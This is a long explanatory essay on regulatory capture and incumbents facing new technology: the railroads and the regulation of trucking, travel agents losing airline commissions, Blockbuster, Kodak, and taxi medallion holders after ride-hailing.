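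Stigler then ran two regressions to estimate each factor's effect on the limits while holding the other factors constant. One covered four-wheel trucks in 1932–33 and the other covered six-wheel trucks.

| | Four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | 3,360 pounds more allowed | 4,370 pounds more allowed |
| 100 more miles in the average rail haul | 2,870 pounds more allowed | 7,880 pounds more allowed |
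| 10 percentage points more good highway | 2,641 pounds more allowed | 2,528 pounds more allowed |
| Share of the variation explained | 50% | 24% |

All the effects go in the direction Stigler expected. Highways are not statistically significant in the six-wheel regression, although Stigler wrote that all three factors were. Their t-value, the estimate divided by its standard error, is 1.15, below the usual threshold of about 2. Farm trucks barely reach the threshold, at 2.01.

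The results also show that railroads were only one of the interests involved. The weight limit for four-wheel trucks was 33,600 pounds in New York and 18,000 in Kentucky. Stigler's equation predicts about 30,000 and 20,000. New York's farm trucks account for 6,700 pounds of the predicted difference between the two states, and its better highways account for 5,200. New York's railroads had more reason to want a low limit because their hauls were shorter than Kentucky's, but the shorter hauls lower the state's predicted limit by only 1,800 pounds.

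### What critics say about the test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has offered another explanation of the result, which Carrigan and Coglianese summarize in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. States with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Where people are spread out, freight has to travel further to reach customers and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might also allow heavier trucks. Stigler's regressions don't control for population density, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

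The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls the analysis crude and points out that Stigler did no robustness checks. The data on rail hauls are also rough, because Stigler took each railroad company's average haul and assumed it was the same in every state where the company operated.

In ProMarket (2021), Carpenter objects more broadly to Stigler's way of reasoning. Stigler later wrote that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. On this view, if a rule helps established firms, they must have been behind it. Carpenter showed with a mathematical model that this does not follow. A neutral regulator has more data on older firms than on new ones, so it is less uncertain about them and can reasonably treat them more favourably. This looks like capture even if no firm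 has influenced the regulator. Carpenter and colleagues found that the model fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's theory does. Established drug companies also fought the laws of 1938 and 1962, which they should have wanted if Stigler's theory were right.

These objections weaken the regressions more than they weaken the claim about railroads. A truck does the same damage to a road whether it serves one railroad station or two, so it is hard to explain the Texas and Louisiana rule as anything but protection. The lawsuits also show what the railroads wanted, without any need to infer it from who benefited.

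### The Motor Carrier Act of 1935

After the 1925 ruling, only Congress could regulate interstate trucking. A Senate bill followed almost at once, with hearings in 1926, but Congress did not pass a law until August 1935. Unlike a firm in sudden collapse, the railroads could wait that long because they still had most of their traffic.

According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's collection, Joseph Eastman, an ICC commissioner and the Federal Coordinator of Transportation, based the bill that became law on one from 1934. That earlier bill went back to a draft that the association of state regulators had worked on with a committee of railroad executives and a committee of truckers, so the railroads helped write the rules for their competitor.

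State regulators wanted a federal law to fill the gap that the Supreme Court had left. According to Moore's *Trucking Deregulation*, the ICC also lobbied for the Act. The agency had studied trucking in two national investigations, and the Act would greatly enlarge its work.

Truckers were divided over regulation. Jack Keeshin, who ran a large trucking company in Chicago, toured the country campaigning for it and complained of "gypsy operators" who would haul goods for whatever they could get. Clinton Reynolds, who managed a trucking company with permits from Washington and Oregon, recalled that the permits "were not worth much" because neither state could stop competitors from operating without them. Both men ran established businesses, which low-priced newcomers threatened at least as much as the railroads did.

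The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, was reluctant to accept new federal regulation. It preferred the code that truckers had under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that let industries write rules to limit their own competition. At its convention in October 1934, one of its leaders opposed federal regulation unless it was the only way for truckers to get higher rates, and even then did not want the ICC in charge. Many truckers suspected the agency of being "railroad minded". Moore writes that the association changed its position after the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in 1935. The ICC agreed to set up a separate bureau for trucks and buses.

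The strongest opposition came from people who shipped goods by truck. Nine organizations, including the American Farm Bureau Federation, the National Grange and the retail druggists' association, wrote to the Senate in April 1935. They argued that the bill would raise the cost of trucking, make it less flexible and force out small operators (Sperling, 1957, *The Agricultural Exemption in Interstate Trucking*). Senator Burton Wheeler, who was managing the bill, dismissed the claim that truck rates would rise to railroad levels as "pure propaganda". The House then exempted trucks that carried only livestock, fish or unmanufactured farm products, and trucks run by farmers or their cooperatives. The exemption covered rules on rates, routes and permits, but not safety rules.

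The farmers won exemptions from most of the Act, though they did not stop it. They were numerous and organized, and they used the new technology every day. Stigler's regressions suggest that they had similar influence over weight limits.

### What the Act did

The Act required new interstate truckers, unless exempt, to obtain a certificate showing that "public convenience and necessity" called for the service. Truckers already operating in 1935 could claim a certificate under a grandfather clause if they could document their past business. The ICC received about 89,000 such claims and granted fewer than a third, often with tight limits on routes and goods. Newcomers had even less chance, because the ICC turned them down if an existing trucker said it was willing to provide the service. By Stigler's figures, the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,003 in 1967, although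 the freight they carried grew enormously.

The Act also controlled prices. Truckers had to file each rate 30 days in advance, and anyone could inspect it. If a railroad or another trucker protested, the ICC normally suspended the rate while it investigated, and rejected it if it fell below the agency's estimate of the full cost. A railroad could therefore delay a competitor's price cut by objecting. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to let truckers set rates jointly.

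The farm exemption makes it possible to estimate what these rules cost. In the 1950s the courts decided that frozen fruit and vegetables, and fresh and frozen dressed poultry, counted as farm products, so truckers could carry them without rate control. The Department of Agriculture found that rates then fell by about a third for fresh poultry, 36% for frozen poultry and 19% for frozen fruit and vegetables. This is better evidence than Moore's international comparison, because the countries he compared differed in many ways besides regulation. He found that rates were 75% higher in countries with heavy regulation than in countries with little or none.

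Some of the money was wasted. A trucker might have a permit to carry tiles from one city to another but no permit to carry anything back. If a company allowed to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo bought another firm's right to drive from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it had to take freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, even though the direct road was much shorter.

The Act did not stop the railroads from losing market share. Their share of intercity freight fell from 73.9% in 1932 to 43.0% in 1963, while the trucks' share rose from 9.2% to 23.8%. The estimates for the two years use somewhat different methods, but that cannot explain a change this large. The railroads might have lost traffic even faster without the Act, but Charles Morgan, a former ICC economist who had helped plan it, thought regulation gave trucking the stable base from which it grew.

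Protection from trucks also had a drawback for the railroads, because the regulations on them stayed in place. Eastman's office had considered relaxing railroad regulation as an alternative to regulating trucks, but Congress extended regulation to trucks instead. By 1965 the railroads were asking to be regulated less.

### The truckers as defenders of the rules

Once newcomers could hardly get a permit, existing permits became valuable. By the 1970s, the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Drivers gained too, because regulated firms paid their union members about 50% more than comparable workers earned elsewhere. Because newcomers were shut out, truckers had as much reason to lobby as a declining industry, even though their industry was growing.

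The railroads had wanted to restrain trucking, but within 22 years of the Act, truckers were also trying to use its permit system to restrain the railroads. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States* (1957), the truckers' lobby contested a trucking certificate for a railroad-owned company. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected its argument that the ICC had to limit such a company to work that supported the parent railroad's trains.

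When presidents tried to loosen the rules, the American Trucking Associations and the drivers' union, the Teamsters, resisted. In 1971 the White House declined to back a proposal from the Department of Transportation because the Teamsters opposed it. If governments required AI companies to hold permits, the companies that already had them might similarly come to defend the system.

Congress nevertheless passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which made it much easier to get a permit and gave truckers more freedom over prices. Shippers, consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader and liberals such as Senator Edward Kennedy supported it. Moore thinks appointments to the ICC probably mattered most. Presidents Ford and Carter had chosen commissioners who favoured competition and were going to deregulate trucking anyway, so Congress acted partly to limit how far the commissioners went.

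Carrigan and Coglianese point out that this is awkward for Stigler's theory, because an organized industry lost rules worth a great deal to it. Stigler had also dismissed the idea of changing the ICC by appealing to the people who appoint its members, but new appointments did much to change it. The theory seems better at explaining why industries seek protection than at predicting how long they will keep it.

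Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, though some of the drop may be due to the recession at the end of the period. The number of licensed carriers rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990, and permits that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless. The share of trucking workers in unions fell from around 60% in the late 1970s to 28% in 1985.

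Congress also partly deregulated the railroads in 1980, and the two industries began to cooperate more. Traffic that combined trains and trucks grew by 70% between 1981 and 1986. Keeshin had tried combining the two in the early 1930s by putting truck trailers on the Rock Island Railroad's flatcars. The service had to stop after other railroads and freight forwarders complained about its rates, and no one resumed it for more than 20 years.

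## Travel agents, Blockbuster and Kodak: collapse without protection

The railroads won a federal law against their competitors, and that law produced hearings, agency records and decades of research. An industry that loses its customers without asking for help produces very little of this. Anyone who studies only famous lobbying fights will therefore think that threatened industries always resist, an error caused by selection bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 industries lose their markets to new technologies, 20 of them lobby for protection and 10 get it. Someone who looks only at the 20 will find that all of them lobbied and half succeeded, but of the full 100, only 20% lobbied and 10% won protection.

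US travel agents, the video-rental chain Blockbuster and the photographic film manufacturer Kodak all lost their markets without winning government protection. The agents lobbied for years, Blockbuster apparently never asked for help, and Kodak asked for help against a rival film manufacturer. Lobbying can leave a public record even when it fails. The evidence is much better for the agents because Congress held hearings about them and set up a national commission.

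### How the agents lost their commissions

Airlines used to pay travel agents a percentage of each ticket's price. By the early 1990s this "base commission" was 10%, according to *The Travel Agency System Today*, by the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry. Passengers paid the same fare whether they bought from an agent or from the airline, so the agent's help seemed free. Agencies that sold a lot of one airline's tickets also earned bonuses called overrides, which many small agencies never received.

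Travel agents' commissions grew from 4.2% of the airlines' operating expenses in 1978 to 11.3% in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Airlines Agree to Settle Antitrust Suit*. United tried to cut them in 1981 and American in 1983, but both failed. An airline that cut alone risked having agents send passengers to its rivals. In February 1995 Delta capped commissions, and the other big airlines followed. More cuts came over the next seven years. Each time, one airline moved first and most of its large rivals copied it, usually within two weeks, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2009) in *In re Travel Agent Commission Antitrust Litigation*.

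| Date | Base commission on domestic tickets | Agent's pay on a $400 round trip | Agent's pay on a $1,000 round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $100 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $20 | $50 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

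Agents could have punished Delta by booking passengers on other airlines, but the commission found that Delta lost no agency business. TWA restored the old rate in 1995 to settle a lawsuit, but its sales did not increase, and it brought the cap back some months later. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, since avoiding an airline meant annoying customers with less convenient flights, and each agent could leave that to the others.

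Antitrust law also made it risky for agents to act together. TWA's settlement tied part of its future commissions to how much agents across the country increased its sales. The U.S. Department of Justice objected in *Justice Department Announces Antitrust Review of Proposed Settlement* (1995) that a deal between all travel agents and one airline, at the expense of other airlines, raised "serious competitive concerns". An organized boycott of Delta would presumably have raised greater antitrust concerns.

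The first cap came before passengers could book online. Airlines began offering online booking in 1996, and electronic tickets, introduced a year earlier, removed the need to post paper ones. The airlines then drew customers to their websites with extra frequent-flyer miles and fares that did not appear in agents' booking systems. In 1999 airlines spent an average of $45.93 to distribute a ticket through a traditional agent and $23.40 through their own websites, according to *Airline Ticketing* (2003), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Between 1999 and 2002 the share of tickets booked online rose from 7% to 30%, and the share booked through traditional agents fell from 67% to 46%.

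Travel agents' total commissions peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997, but their airline sales kept growing until 2000. The number of agencies fell from 23,937 in 1994 to 18,425 at the end of 2001 and 16,470 by the middle of 2002. The last part of this decline followed a recession and the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the internet and the commission cuts cannot account for all of it.

### What the agents asked for

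At the House Subcommittee on Aviation's hearing *Issues of Concern to the Travel Agent Community* (1998), travel agents had two former congressmen on their side and a very friendly chairman. The airlines declined to attend. The agents supported a bill that would have told the Department of Transportation to investigate how airlines sold tickets and to correct any anticompetitive behaviour. Paul Ruden of the American Society of Travel Agents (ASTA), the main trade association, told the subcommittee that agents were not asking Congress to solve the problems itself.

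Travel agents also wanted to change a preemption rule. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines, and some courts had decided that it also blocked ordinary lawsuits under state law. When railroads wanted limits on trucks, they had started with state legislatures and commissions. Travel agents had offices in every state too, but the 1978 Act left states largely unable to restrict airlines on their behalf.

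In 2000 Congress passed a weaker version of the bill, which created the national commission, and later gave the commission $1 million. ASTA's *Legislative Updates* (2001) lists this among the year's achievements. ASTA also persuaded the Federal Trade Commission to exempt most agency transactions from a new privacy rule. ASTA's more ambitious bill would have given customers access to every fare however they bought their tickets. It had 30 cosponsors in the House and three in the Senate, and ASTA had to plan a new version for the next Congress.

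ASTA's largest request came two weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Congress had already approved $15 billion for the airlines. Ruden (2001), in *Federal Aid for Travel Agencies*, asked for $4 billion in grants and interest-free loans. ASTA also wanted Congress to ban further commission cuts while airlines received federal aid. One agency with five front-line agents had earned $38.97 from air tickets in the week of the attacks. Congress did not provide the $4 billion, and less than six months later the airlines stopped paying base commissions.

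The agents' best result in court was an early settlement. They had sued the airlines for conspiring to impose the 1995 cap, and six airlines paid $86 million to end the case. That was less than one year's savings for Delta alone, which Aviation Daily estimated at $100 million. ASTA accepted the money partly because the Justice Department would not let the court lift the cap, even if a jury found a conspiracy. After legal fees, the settlement came to about $2,000 for each of the 33,000 agents in the case. A bond-fund manager told the Los Angeles Times that it was "kind of like severance pay". Campbell reports in *Dividing The Spoils* that the agents then argued over how to divide it. Some corporate agencies wanted shares based on the commissions each had lost, but only 8.3% of ASTA's members chose that method in a poll.

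Later lawsuits failed. Forty-nine agencies sued in 2003 over the whole series of cuts, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in 2009. Airlines may legally copy each other's prices unless they have agreed to do so, and the majority, with one judge dissenting, found too little in the complaint to suggest an agreement. United's bankruptcy had also ended the claims against it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Courthouse News' *No High Court Review for Airline Antitrust Case*.

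The regulator was slow as well as unhelpful. ASTA filed a complaint against 16 airlines in October 1999 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *The American Society of Travel Agents, Inc., and Joseph Galloway 2002-9-2*, 2002). The department dismissed it in September 2002, by which time agents had lost the 5% commission they were earning when they complained.

The agents told the commission that airlines had a right to sell directly to passengers, and they never asked the government to stop them. They complained about unequal access to fares, and above all about Orbitz, a booking site owned by the five largest US airlines. Its contracts required member airlines to give it any fare they posted on their own or other websites.

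### What the national commission decided

At least two of the commission's nine members came from travel agencies. In November 2002 it reported that agents were in distress but recommended no new law or regulation to reverse their decline. TravelMole's *Report rules out help for US agents* (2002) quotes the commission as blaming "economic forces that lie beyond the ability of regulation to control".

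The commission first concluded that consumers had "benefited greatly", because they could compare more fares and buy tickets more cheaply. It also held that governments do not normally tell companies how to distribute their products or protect businesses from a shift in demand. In *Impediments to Agency Use of Web Fares*, it agreed with the agents that airlines were making their work harder by keeping some fares out of the agents' booking systems. But it thought that airlines might withdraw their cheapest fares if they had to offer them everywhere. It asked the government only to consider whether Orbitz should keep its contract clause. The Justice Department closed its investigation of Orbitz in 2003 without taking action.

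The agents got two small recommendations. One was a neutral arbiter to settle disputes over debit memos, the bills that airlines send to agencies they accuse of charging the wrong fare. The other was a box on each ticket to show the agent's fee. The Department of Transportation rejected both in *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents* (2005), saying that it had no authority to impose them and saw no market failure that would justify a new law.

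ASTA publicly applauded the commission's report, which puzzled the trade columnist Robert Carlsen (2002) in *A Baffling Conclusion*. John Hawks, who led a rival association of small agencies, was disappointed but not surprised. He told Chandler (2002), in *A Foregone Conclusion?*, that for small retailers "there's just not the lobbying effort out there".

### Which agencies survived

GAO found that agencies selling more than $50 million of air travel a year nearly doubled their total sales after 1995, while sales at agencies with less than $2 million fell by 32%. Big agencies served companies, whose staff had complicated trips and often had to book through an approved agency. They also received two kinds of income that small agencies mostly lacked: airlines kept paying them overrides, and booking-system companies paid them for using their systems. The average amount each booking-system company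 paid to agencies rose from $22.3 million in 1995 to $233.4 million in 2002.

Smaller agencies survived mainly by charging customers fees and by selling things other than flights. Fewer than 3% of agencies charged a fee for air tickets before 1995, and the commission expected 95% to do so by 2002. Customers could now see what an agent cost, and airlines charged no such fee on their own websites. Many small agencies specialized in cruises, hiking trips or a particular region, which made them less dependent on airlines.

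### Blockbuster

Blockbuster had about 9,000 video-rental shops at its peak in 2004 and filed for bankruptcy in September 2010, owing around $1 billion. It had lost customers to Netflix, which sent DVDs by post and later streamed films, and to Redbox, which rented discs from machines in supermarkets.

Blockbuster does not appear to have sought protection from either of them. There is no well-known bill, petition or public campaign, though it could have made a quiet request. Its main dealings with the government over competition concerned its bid to take over a rival, Hollywood Video, which it dropped in 2005 while the Federal Trade Commission was reviewing it. It did, however, bring an antitrust counterclaim when Netflix sued it for patent infringement in 2006, and the two companies settled the next year.

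A rule that hurt Netflix but spared Blockbuster would have been hard to design. In 2007 the Postal Service's inspector general suggested an extra charge on DVD envelopes that jammed sorting machines. But Blockbuster had been renting DVDs by post since 2004, so it used the same technology as Netflix.

Blockbuster got a little protection from its suppliers. In 2010 several film studios made Netflix and Redbox wait 28 days for new DVDs, while Blockbuster could rent them out at once. The studios did this to protect their own DVD sales, and it came too late to save Blockbuster.

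### Kodak

Kodak did ask the US government for help, but against Fuji, a Japanese film manufacturer. In May 1995 it filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a US company ask the government to act against unfair foreign trade practices. Kodak argued that the Japanese government had helped Fuji establish exclusive ties with the wholesalers who supplied shops. Kodak had about 10% of the Japanese film market and Fuji about 70%.

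The US government largely accepted Kodak's complaint and took Japan to the World Trade Organization in 1996. A panel rejected the case in 1998 because the United States had not shown that the Japanese government's measures put imported film at a disadvantage. The United States did not appeal.

Winning would have given Kodak a larger share of a market that was about to disappear. Film sales began to collapse in the early 2000s as people bought digital cameras, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Fuji lost its film market too, but survived by moving into other businesses, such as medical equipment and materials for flat screens.

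The petition was understandable in 1995, when film earned most of Kodak's profits and few people owned a digital camera. Trade law also gave Kodak a procedure to use against a foreign competitor, but no comparable procedure existed against a better technology. Kodak had itself helped invent that technology. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and the company sold its digital-imaging patents for about $525 million while in bankruptcy.

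### Why none of them got protection

Techdirt's *Travel Agent Complaint Against Orbitz Tossed Out* (2002) attributed the agents' lack of protection to political weakness. It argued that if they had been as well organized and as generous to politicians as the recording industry, Congress would have been full of bills against online ticketing. This is partly right, since the average agency had six employees and could never have met the fixed cost of lobbying alone. But the agents did have associations, lobbyists and bills in Congress. They also had much of what Callander calls message and location, because they were small family businesses on main streets across the country, and about half were owned by women or minorities. These advantages won them sympathy and a government commission, but no money and no restraint on the airlines.

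The split between large and small agencies probably hurt their chances of protection more than the number of owners did. Agencies with over $50 million in sales made up less than 1% of the total and sold almost 60% of the tickets, so by Olson's reasoning they should have paid for a campaign on behalf of all agencies. But they had the least need for one, because the airlines were still paying them, and the commission understood that overrides had gone up since base commissions ended. Scattered ownership also can't explain why Blockbuster and Kodak went unprotected, since each was a single large company.

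The speed of the collapse doesn't explain much about the agents' case either. Seven years passed between the first cap on their commissions and the last cut, and the railroad law took only about nine years to pass after the first federal bill. Delay did hurt the agents, since the commission reported eight months after airlines ended base commissions. But its objections to intervening would have applied just as well in 1998. The agents' lobby also survived the collapse. *ASTA Claims Victory for Travel Agents in FAA Bill Compromise* (Peterson, 2018) reports that ASTA was still keeping unwanted rules out of an aviation bill in 2018.

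Misjudgment explains Blockbuster's case best. In late 2008 its chief executive, Jim Keyes, said that Netflix and Redbox were not even on its radar as competitors. If the company believed this, it had no reason to ask for protection from them. The travel agents sued within months of the first commission cap, so they knew they were in trouble, though they may have been slow to see how much the internet would matter.

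The commission refused help mainly because consumers had gained, and the agents had made this argument easier to use against them by presenting their own case as a defence of consumers. But gains to customers do not always prevent protection. Congress regulated trucking in 1935 even though shippers benefited from cheap trucking. One difference is that many established truckers wanted the 1935 Act, whereas the airlines did not want Congress to regulate their ticket sales.

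The agents' lack of any legal right to their commissions probably mattered at least as much. Taxi owners held city permits when ride-hailing arrived, but a travel agent had only a contract whose terms the airline could change without notice. Antitrust law let the agents sue over a conspiracy and collect damages, but it did not oblige any airline to keep paying them. To restore their income, Congress would have had to set the price of a service in an industry it had deregulated in 1978, and even ASTA did not ask for that, except as a temporary freeze while the airlines were relying on federal aid.

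## Taxi owners after ride-hailing

Unlike travel agents, taxi owners had a legal limit on their competition. Many cities required a permit to run a taxi and issued only a fixed number. Uber and Lyft, whose apps let passengers order a car by phone, still took much of the taxis' business in the 2010s. But the limit gave the owners a claim on the governments that had created the permits, and several governments paid them.

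### What a medallion was

New York calls its taxi permit a medallion, after the metal badge on the taxi's hood. According to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel that reported to the mayor and city council, the city created the system in 1937, when at least 16,900 taxis were competing for passengers. The city's aldermen blamed the number of taxis for low earnings and crowded streets. They capped the number of licences at 13,595 and let existing holders keep theirs. Some owners let their licences lapse, and from the 1940s until 1996 there were only 11,787.

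Owners could sell their medallions, so the price of a medallion came to include the value of the extra income created by the cap. Suppose the cap raises an owner's income by $15,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return. The medallion will then sell for $300,000 (all three figures are invented). The owner who sells at that price keeps the gain, while the buyer earns only an ordinary return and loses the $300,000 if the cap stops working. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. The people who fight hardest for an old privilege may therefore never have profited from it.

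New York's cap also covered only medallion taxis, not the car services that took booked trips. From 1987, medallion taxis could pick up only passengers who hailed them on the street. This division protected taxis while hailing one was easier than booking a car. Ride-hailing apps made booking easy, and because their rides count as booked trips, the cap did not apply to them.

### Prices, debts and lenders

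A medallion, or taxi permit, cost about $200,000 in 2002. The average price reached $1.25 million in 2012 and fell to $188,000 by 2018, according to task force figures reported by WEIS Radio. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) gives a price of about $1.3 million in 2014 and $250,000 two years later. A loss of about 80% in two years meets the definition of sudden collapse used here, at least for the medallion's value.

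Many drivers had borrowed to buy their medallions. A 2019 city review found that the drivers it surveyed typically owed about $500,000 (CU Times, 2019). By September of that year, more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy, according to the Associated Press (2019), and people had blamed the crisis for a string of suicides among drivers.

Some of the lenders were credit unions that made mostly medallion loans. In June 2018 these made up about 71% of the loans at Melrose Credit Union, according to CU Times' *More Aggressive Approach Needed by NCUA to Curb SIF Losses* (2019). Melrose and another taxi lender, LOMTO, failed, and the credit union that absorbed them refused to take any of their taxi loans. A third taxi lender, Bay Ridge, needed an emergency merger. In 2020 the federal credit union regulator sold a large batch of medallion loans to Marblegate, an investment firm.

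People disagree about how much of this Uber caused. Rosenthal, who investigated the market for the New York Times, traced much of the damage to a few industry leaders who pushed up prices and steered thousands of drivers into reckless loans. The lawyer Matthew Daus instead calls the crisis "primarily the result of Uber's exponential growth", in Windels Marx's *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report* (2020). Daus chaired the city's taxi regulator from 2001 to 2010, during much of the price rise. Reckless lending explains why drivers owed so much, and competition from Uber is the obvious reason the price fell when it did. Without the loans, owners would still have lost an investment, but far fewer would have gone bankrupt.

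### The cap that failed in 2015

Uber started in New York in 2011, before the city had rules for ride-hailing apps, and entered almost every other market the same way. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) argues that this was a new route to regulatory change. Uber successfully disregarded taxi rules that legislators had not repealed, and governments then wrote a separate set of rules for ride-hailing.

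In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing while the city studied its effect on traffic. Taxi interests had given more than half a million dollars to his 2013 campaign. Uber responded by adding a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed passengers the long waits they could supposedly expect under a cap and let them send a protest to the city with one tap. Marxist Sociology Blog's *We Break It, You Buy It* (2022) reports that Uber also presented itself as a remedy for racism in the taxi trade, and that this split the politicians most likely to support a cap. The city dropped the plan within days.

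In Grossman and Helpman's terms, the taxi owners had made their contributions, but the politician also had to weigh the harm to the public. Uber showed the public that harm before it happened.

### What had changed by 2018

In August 2018 the city council froze new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and later extended the freeze. It also told the taxi regulator to set minimum pay for the apps' drivers.

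In the meantime, the number of for-hire vehicles in the city had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, which added to traffic and left each driver with fewer passengers. The suicides had drawn attention to drivers' debts, and scandals over Uber's workplace culture had hurt its reputation. Uber was also so large by then that a freeze probably had little effect on its passengers.

The coalition behind the cap had changed too. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance had begun to organize Uber's drivers as well as taxi drivers. According to Marxist Sociology Blog, it argued that both groups came from the same immigrant communities and had the same problems. The organizing made it harder for Uber to claim that it spoke for its drivers. A freeze also suited drivers already working for Uber, because it kept out new competitors. In 2015, these drivers had more reason to side with the company.

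The freeze did not rescue the owners. A year later, medallions still sold for less than $200,000, because their old price had depended on a limit of about 13,600 taxis and the freeze still allowed 100,000 competing cars.

### Who wanted what

The taxi industry had at least four interests in this fight. Drivers who leased their cabs wanted fewer cars on the road and higher pay, but had no reason to want expensive medallions, which tend to mean expensive leases. Fleet owners and investors wanted medallion prices to recover. Lenders wanted repayment, so they sided with fleet owners on a cap but opposed indebted drivers on everything else.

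Owner-drivers mainly needed their debts cut. Bhairavi Desai, who founded the Alliance, said about 3,000 of them owed more than their medallions were worth. Their average debt was about $600,000, and Desai wanted lenders to forgive all but $150,000 of it, according to infonews.ca's *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*. Some also had a complaint against the city, which had sold them their medallions at auctions in 2013 and 2014, when prices were near their peak. Daus said the city had made more than $409 million from those sales and should give it back.

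The ride-hailing companies also offered money. PYMNTS's *$500M Rescue Plan Considered For Debt-Burdened Taxi Drivers* mentions a plan from Uber, Lyft and their smaller rival Via to help medallion owners. Before the 2018 vote, the companies had proposed a $100 million fund in place of the cap, but the council refused. This fits Comin and Hobijn's reasoning well, because the winners offered to pay the losers when the losers could do them some harm.

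### Debt relief in 2021

De Blasio refused a bailout in 2019, although several council members supported a partial one, according to Gothamist's *De Blasio Proposes Tougher Rules For Taxi Industry*. In January 2020 the task force suggested that the city find "mission-driven" investors to buy the loans and forgive most of the debt. The Alliance wanted the city itself to guarantee the loans, and the New York City Comptroller backed that idea in *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020).

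The city's first programme, in March 2021, was much weaker. It offered grants of up to $20,000 to owners whose lenders cut the loan balance by at least 20% and the monthly payment to $2,000 or less. Drivers camped outside City Hall that autumn, and some went on hunger strike for 15 days. In November the city, the Alliance and Marblegate agreed on a deal with a $30,000 grant, a remaining loan of at most $170,000, and a city guarantee against default. Monthly payments are capped at $1,234, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report for Calendar Year 2023*.

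The guarantee made this attractive to lenders. A lender owed $500,000 on a medallion that would sell for $150,000 could recover at most $150,000 by foreclosing, whereas the deal gave it $30,000 in cash and a safe loan of $170,000. By the end of 2023, 1,727 owners had used the guarantee and only 243 the earlier programme. Across both programmes, lenders had forgiven $451 million and the city had paid $64 million in grants, or about $7 forgiven for each $1 of grants. Much of the forgiven debt was probably uncollectable anyway, so the forgiveness cost lenders less than $451 million.

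The relief came seven years after the peak, too late for owners who had already gone bankrupt, and it didn't revive the trade. Lenders foreclosed on 265 medallions in 2023, and that December about a third of all medallions were in storage.

### Governments that paid permit holders

Several Australian states and the Canadian province of Quebec legalized ride-hailing and compensated permit holders directly.

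| Place | What happened to the permits | What holders received |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | The state legalized ride-hailing in 2015 and later removed the limit on taxi licences | A$20,000 a licence at first, for up to two licences; from 2022, another A$150,000 for each Sydney licence |
| Victoria | The state ended its limited licences in 2017 | A$100,000 for the first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more |
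| Quebec | The province passed a law in 2019 to abolish permits | About C$814 million in total, based on what owners had paid |
| New York City | The city kept medallions and froze new ride-hailing licences in 2018 | US$64 million in grants and US$451 million in forgiven debt by the end of 2023 |

Passengers paid for much of the compensation to taxi owners. New South Wales and Victoria charged a levy of A$1 on each taxi or ride-hailing trip, and Quebec charged C$0.90. It is hard to organize opposition to such a small charge. The ride-hailing companies could also keep operating, so the compensation cost them far less than a ban would have.

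The owners still lost a lot of money. Victoria's payment for a single licence was about a fifth of the roughly A$500,000 that Melbourne licences had sold for at their peak. Owners in Sydney waited about seven years for the larger payment. Some owners got more through the courts. In 2024 a Quebec trial court awarded permit holders about C$144 million on top of what the province had paid. That year Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action by Australian taxi and hire-car operators and drivers.

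### Countries that restricted the service

Germany restricted Uber the most of the three countries Thelen compares. Uber began offering its cheap service with unlicensed drivers there in April 2014, and taxi companies immediately went to court. The operator of a national taxi app won an injunction against Uber in September, and a Frankfurt court effectively banned the service nationwide in March 2015.

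Germany and the United States had both regulated taxis heavily, so the strictness of the old rules can't explain why Uber did so much better in American cities. Thelen argues that the fight was about different questions in the two countries. American city councils and state legislatures debated consumer choice in public, and Uber could play one city off against another. German taxi companies had national associations, and they took the dispute to court, where the question was whether Uber was breaking the law.

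The speed of the legal response also mattered. The early injunctions made it hard for Uber to recruit drivers, so passengers had long waits and never came to depend on it. In the United States, however, Uber already had customers who would object by the time politicians considered a limit.

In Sweden, which had removed its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, the conflict was about tax. Uber sent drivers their fares from the Netherlands, so the Swedish tax agency couldn't see what they earned. Taxi companies, unions and the tax authorities formed an alliance over this. Uber ended its service with unlicensed drivers in 2016, and the government prepared rules that would let the licensed service continue if the tax agency could get the data it needed.

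Thelen supports the argument with a count of 631 newspaper articles. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles but 23% of the American ones, while tax authorities were among the main actors only in Sweden. The count can't show whether news coverage influenced the legal response to Uber or the reverse. German newspapers may have treated Uber as a lawbreaker partly because courts had already ruled against it.

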